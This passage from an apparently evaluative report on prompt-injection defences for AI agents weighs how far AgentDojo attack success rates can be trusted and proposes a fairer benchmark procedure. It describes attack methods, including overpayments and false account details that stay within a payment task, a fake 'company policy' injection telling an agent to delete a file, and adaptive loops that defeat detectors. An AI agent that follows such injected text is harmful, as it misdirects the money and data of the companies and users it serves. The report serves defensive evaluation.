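Testers who had already seen many prompts refused 5 percent of the time, and at that rate the chance is about 40 percent. Both figures are optimistic, because a user who accepts payee 9020 once will probably accept it again. But without a cap, the attacker could take the whole amount with a single approval.

Willison argues for redesign. He sees no reliable way to protect people who combine tools themselves except to keep all three capabilities from being present together. For GitHub, one session could read public issues with a narrow token, while another worked on private code without reading the issues. For payments, the company could use the tool described earlier that takes only an invoice number. Redesign protects the company even if the user is careless and nobody is watching the accounts. But some useful tasks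 need all three capabilities, such as answering a customer's email with details from that customer's file.

The choice should depend on the kind of harm. Caps and weekly checks are probably enough for small payments. Redesign should come first for private data, because a leak can't be reversed. Approval is best kept for the few tasks that can't be split and are hard to undo.

Companies could test this division without running any attacks by replaying a month of ordinary sessions under each session rule and counting the tasks it would have blocked. If 3 percent of tasks needed all three capabilities, redesign would take little work, but at 40 percent, most companies would probably prefer approvals. A company could also estimate how long a theft might go unnoticed by having the assistant make small false payments to an account the company secretly controls and counting the days until the finance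 team asks about them. Multiplying that number by the daily limit gives a realistic estimate of how much the company could lose despite the cap.

Chu found that none of the benchmarks in the survey tested harm that builds up across sessions. Tests for such harm would have to run attacks over days and across sessions, and measure the money and records lost as well as the share of attacks that succeeded.

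## How far the published test results can be trusted

Several of the defences described so far have attack success rates of 1 percent or less on AgentDojo. This means that each defence, running with a particular model, stopped nearly every attack on a particular list. These rates predict how well a defence would protect a company only if the list resembles the attacks the company will face, including attacks that people design after studying the defence.

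### Attacks outside the user's task

All 508 AgentDojo attacks in Zhang and colleagues' study of standing approvals needed an action outside the user's task, so any rule that confines the agent to the task blocks them all. The strictest rules used a list of each task's legitimate actions that the researchers supplied in advance, but a company doesn't have such a list when a user types a new request.

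Suppose a policy for the Alder task allows payments to Alder of up to 500 dollars and email to Priya. A tester tries 100 attacks that need something else, such as a payment to payee 9020, and the policy blocks them all. The tester then tries 100 attacks that use the same tools and recipients as the task. Twenty of these ask for more than 500 dollars, and the policy blocks them. The other 80 ask for a smaller overpayment, a duplicate payment or a false account number in the email to Priya, and they succeed. If *s* is the share of attacks on the list that stay inside the task, the tester will report

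attack success = (1 − *s*) × 0% + *s* × 80%.

The same policy gives 0 percent on a list with no such attacks, 4 percent when they make up 5 percent of the list, and 40 percent when they make up half of the list.

AgentDojo as a whole contains some attacks inside the task. Two of its attacker goals in the travel setting are to steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues left both out of all their tests of Progent. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could change it, and that even a person couldn't detect the change. This is a fair description of what Progent is for, but leaving out these goals removes the kind of attack that rules on tools and arguments handle worst. Suresh and Gao restored both goals when they compared Progent with AgentCap.

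### Attackers who adapt to the defence

AgentDojo's standard attacks also have fixed wording, while a real attacker can rewrite a failed attack and try again. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against attackers who do this. Some defences target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its rules.

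The researchers repeatedly proposed a text, ran it against the defended model, scored the result, and used the score to write a better text. They ran this loop with reinforcement learning, with a search in which a language model rewrites the most successful texts, and with gradient methods, which use the model's internal calculations. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

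| How the defence works | Defences tested | Some results |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Attack success against the first two rose from as low as 1% to over 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | MetaSecAlign went from 2% to 96% |
| Filters text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% against three of them, 71% against PIGuard |
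| Uses a hidden test to reveal an injection | Data Sentinel, MELON | 76% against MELON, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked |

Many of the successful attack texts don't look hostile. One that got past a detector claimed that a new company policy required the agent to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a particular file. On a subset of cases that both people and the automated search attacked, the search succeeded in 69 percent, and the people as a group succeeded in all of them.

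All twelve defences relied on a language model or a classifier to resist or recognise hostile text. The study shows that a defence with a near-zero score on fixed attacks can still fail almost completely against other attacks. That warning applies to the parts of policy systems that rely on a model's judgment, such as DRIFT's isolator or the model that updates Progent's policies. The study didn't test deterministic policy checks on tool calls, so it isn't evidence that a rule such as "pay only Alder" fails under attack.

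An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. The first figure alone would greatly understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the last figure would be about 99 percent, so some cases evidently resist attack far better than others.

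### Adaptive tests of policy checks

An attacker can get past a policy check only by finding a harmful call that the policy permits, or by misleading a model or person who helps set it. That is probably harder than fooling a detector, but few researchers have tested it. Narisetty and colleagues complain that the field has no standard adaptive test for such systems and relies on the kind of evidence that made the earlier defences look strong.

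Progent did well in the existing tests. Shi and colleagues tried planting text aimed at its policy model, and also tried AgentVigil, an automated tool that searches for effective injections. Each raised attack success only marginally.

Narisetty and colleagues, of the company LaunchSafe, repeated part of this on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Averaged over three runs, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. Their own adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time, probably because it was weak. They used a single handwritten template and say that stronger, optimised attacks remain untested. The lower figure doesn't mean that Progent is safer against an attacker who adapts, because such an attacker could go back to the standard text and succeed 4.2 percent of the time.

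A broader test comes from Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, who attacked ten defences on five models. Their attacker doesn't know which defence is running and learns only whether an injection worked:

1. The attacker starts with known injections and ranks them by how many different user requests each one hijacks.
2. A language model studies the ranking and guesses why some texts did better than others.
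3. It writes a new injection, which the attacker tries on the agent and adds to the ranking.
4. After a small number of rounds, the attacker keeps the best new text.

With GPT-4o mini as the agent, five defences kept the success rate of standard attacks near zero. Adaptive attacks got through all of them except Progent. Against PIGuard, the success rate rose from 0 to 28.0 percent. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71 percent against the same detector with an attacker who could also see its confidence score. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, but "tested against adaptive attacks" clearly covers attackers of very different strength.

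These results are encouraging for policy checks, but they have a major limitation because the attackers adapted only their wording and took their goals from the benchmarks. If a policy forbids every call that would achieve a goal, no change of wording will make the attack succeed. A real attacker who learned that the assistant can pay only Alder would stop asking for payments to 9020 and look for something the policy allows. An adaptive test of a policy check therefore has to let the attacker choose the goal as well as the wording.

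### Benchmarks with less tidy tasks

Ma and colleagues also sorted user requests by how much they leave open. In the office example, "pay Alder 180 dollars" gives both the action and its details. "Pay this month's Alder invoice" gives the action, but the agent must find the amount in the invoice. "Deal with the email from Alder" leaves even the action open. Attacks succeeded far more often on requests like the last one. The researchers say people typically leave details to agents, so a benchmark of precise requests makes agents look safer than they are in normal use.

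Precise requests also inflate a defence's measured utility, because a policy model can easily work out what to allow. In the ActGov comparison described earlier, Progent and DRIFT completed less than half as many tasks as an undefended agent on AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) addresses the coverage problem by testing attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. It compares seven defences, including Progent, CaMeL and DRIFT, on agents connected to MCP servers. It measures separately how often a defence removes hostile text and how often it blocks a call, which is useful because a company may want to keep the blocking rules and replace the text filter.

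The type of tool can also change the result. *INFUSE* (2026) tests a coding agent that writes free-form shell commands instead of calls with named arguments. The researchers adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style check to this agent by splitting each command into parts and comparing them with a list of what the task needs. Across five models, with 200 cases each, neither check measurably reduced attack success, although a defence built into the model did. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations, and a test with 200 cases per model could miss a small reduction. Still, Progent's results with tools such as `pay_invoice` may not carry over to a command line.

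AgentDojo also assumes that an agent acts immediately. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that some models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, consistently ask for clarification first, which breaks the benchmark's procedure. A company may want an agent to ask before making a payment, but AgentDojo can't measure the value of asking because nobody is there to answer.

### Policies, scoring rules and models

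People who write a policy for a benchmark usually know what the benchmark contains, as Suresh and Gao did when they wrote AgentCap's policies for AgentDojo. When they tested on InjecAgent, they also used its record of which tool each user task legitimately needs. An administrator would have to guess this. The results on both benchmarks therefore show what a well-informed policy can do.

Small scoring decisions matter when the rates are this low. For one attack in AgentDojo's Slack setting, the scoring code counts the attack as a success if the attacker's tool call appears in the agent's log, even if the defence blocked the call. Shi and colleagues rightly corrected these cases by hand, but a team that used the benchmark unchanged would report a higher rate for the same behaviour.

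The choice of model can affect test results more than the defence does. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with no stored approvals, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite proposed the harmful call in 90.3 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 0.2 percent. Tests of a permission rule that used only Claude Sonnet 5 would record almost no harmful calls, even if the rule allowed everything.

A final attack success rate shows little about how well a defense works without the rate for the same model undefended. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Progent lowered the rate from 6.8 to 0.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, and to 1.0 percent with GPT-4o. The final rate was lower with Claude, but the reduction was larger with GPT-4o, at about 97 percent compared with about 93 percent.

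### Clear reporting in the Jev-Guard tests

*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report zero successful attacks properly. Jev-Guard is a small classifier that reviews an agent's proposed actions and allows them, blocks them or asks a person. The researchers compared it with a larger language model as the guard, using AgentDojo's tools, 64 ordinary tasks and 64 attacks. Neither guard let an attacker reach a complete goal, and the researchers found no partial violations of the policy either.

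They then explain why this is weak evidence:

- The agent without any guard also had no violations, so neither guard gets credit for the zero.
- Their code for detecting partial violations covered only 48 of the 64 attacks. They list the other 16 as unknown and don't count them as safe.
- They settled on that code after the agents had run, so they hadn't committed to it in advance.
- The attacks were fixed, each task ran once, and no person answered when a guard chose to ask.

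The unknown cases make a large difference. If all 16 involved a partial violation, the rate would be 25 percent instead of zero. Even for the 48 known cases, Hu and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval that reaches 7.41 percent. When a test finds no violations in *n* cases, the upper end of this interval (the Wilson interval) is

1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²).

The same formula gives 0.4 percent for 949 attacks, the number in the full AgentDojo set. But that figure depends on the cases being independent samples of the attacks that matter, and AgentDojo's attacks reuse the same 97 user tasks. A larger sample also doesn't help with types of attack that it leaves out.

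Hu and colleagues are equally careful about utility. Jev-Guard completed 51 of the ordinary tasks and the language model 57, but they don't claim a reliable difference because the confidence intervals overlap. The paper's weak point is its abstract, which is all many readers will see. It mentions that neither guard had violations but not that the unguarded agent had none either.

### Why one table can't rank the defences

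Ranking the defences by their published attack success rates would be misleading, as the results for Progent show. Four teams have tested it on AgentDojo, each with a different model, and their attack success rates are 0.8, 1.0, 4.2 and 9.4 percent. Depending on which figure is used, Progent could rank ahead of most of its competitors or behind them.

The share of tasks completed varies just as much. Narisetty and colleagues cite 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks for CaMeL with OpenAI's o3, compared with 67 percent and about half in the results described earlier. The 77 percent comes from runs under attack, while the figure of about half comes from runs without an attack, using a much smaller model.

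The tests are also inconsistent in how they treat approval requests. Progent's main results assume that the user approves every request to expand the agent's permissions, which makes it look less secure than it would be with a careful user. The tests of DRIFT and Prompt Flow Integrity assume that the user refuses, so their results show how secure those defences are when the user never approves an attack.

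Nasr and colleagues warn that even their twelve results may not be comparable with each other, because they followed each defence's original test procedure. A comparison within one paper is safer if its authors ran every system on the same cases. However, they usually built one of those systems and know how to configure it better than the others.

### A test that would allow a ranking

An independent team could compare the defences fairly with the following procedure:

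1. **Use the same models and tools.** Every defence runs with the same MCP servers and the same three or four models, including one that often follows injected text. In a further set of runs, the attacker writes the tool calls directly, which shows what each policy permits when the model offers no resistance.
2. **Keep the tasks secret from the policy writers.** They receive the tool definitions, a description of the company and a fixed number of hours. A second group writes the user tasks, with requests at all three of Ma and colleagues' levels of detail. Systems that generate a policy for each task receive the request when the agent does.
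3. **Attack inside and outside the task.** Half the attacks need an action that the task doesn't, and half misuse the task's own tools and recipients. The team reports the two halves separately.
4. **Let the attackers adapt.** Attackers know the defence and its policy, have equal numbers of attempts, and choose both their wording and their goals. Some are people. The team reports success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.
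5. **Score the effects.** Code compares the final state of the accounts, files and mailboxes with the outcome the user wanted. A call that the defence blocked doesn't count as a successful attack.
6. **Count the approvals.** Each defence runs once with a simulated user who approves everything and once with a user who refuses everything. The team reports the number of requests per task as well as both results.

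Scoring attacks inside the task will take the most work. A payment of $480 to Alder looks normal unless someone has recorded that the company owes $180, so the task writers have to specify the correct result of every task, including what the email to Priya should say. If they can't, the team should follow Hu and colleagues and report the case as unknown.

Ideally, the published results would report the attack success rate with and without each defence, its utility with and without attacks, the time and model fees it requires, and the hours people spent on its policy. Without the last figure, a defence that needs a week of expert preparation would look as practical as one that works immediately.

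*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) already follows part of this plan. It evaluates every family of defences by its effects, under the same assumptions about the attacker, and includes adaptive attackers and a fully compromised model. It also varies how complete the policies are and how well the code checks arguments. This matters because a company's first policy will probably have gaps that a researcher's doesn't.

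The team would need roughly 420 independent attacks of each kind for each defence to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true attack success rate of 1 percent from one of 4 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Many of the published differences between leading systems are no bigger than this gap of 3 percentage points.
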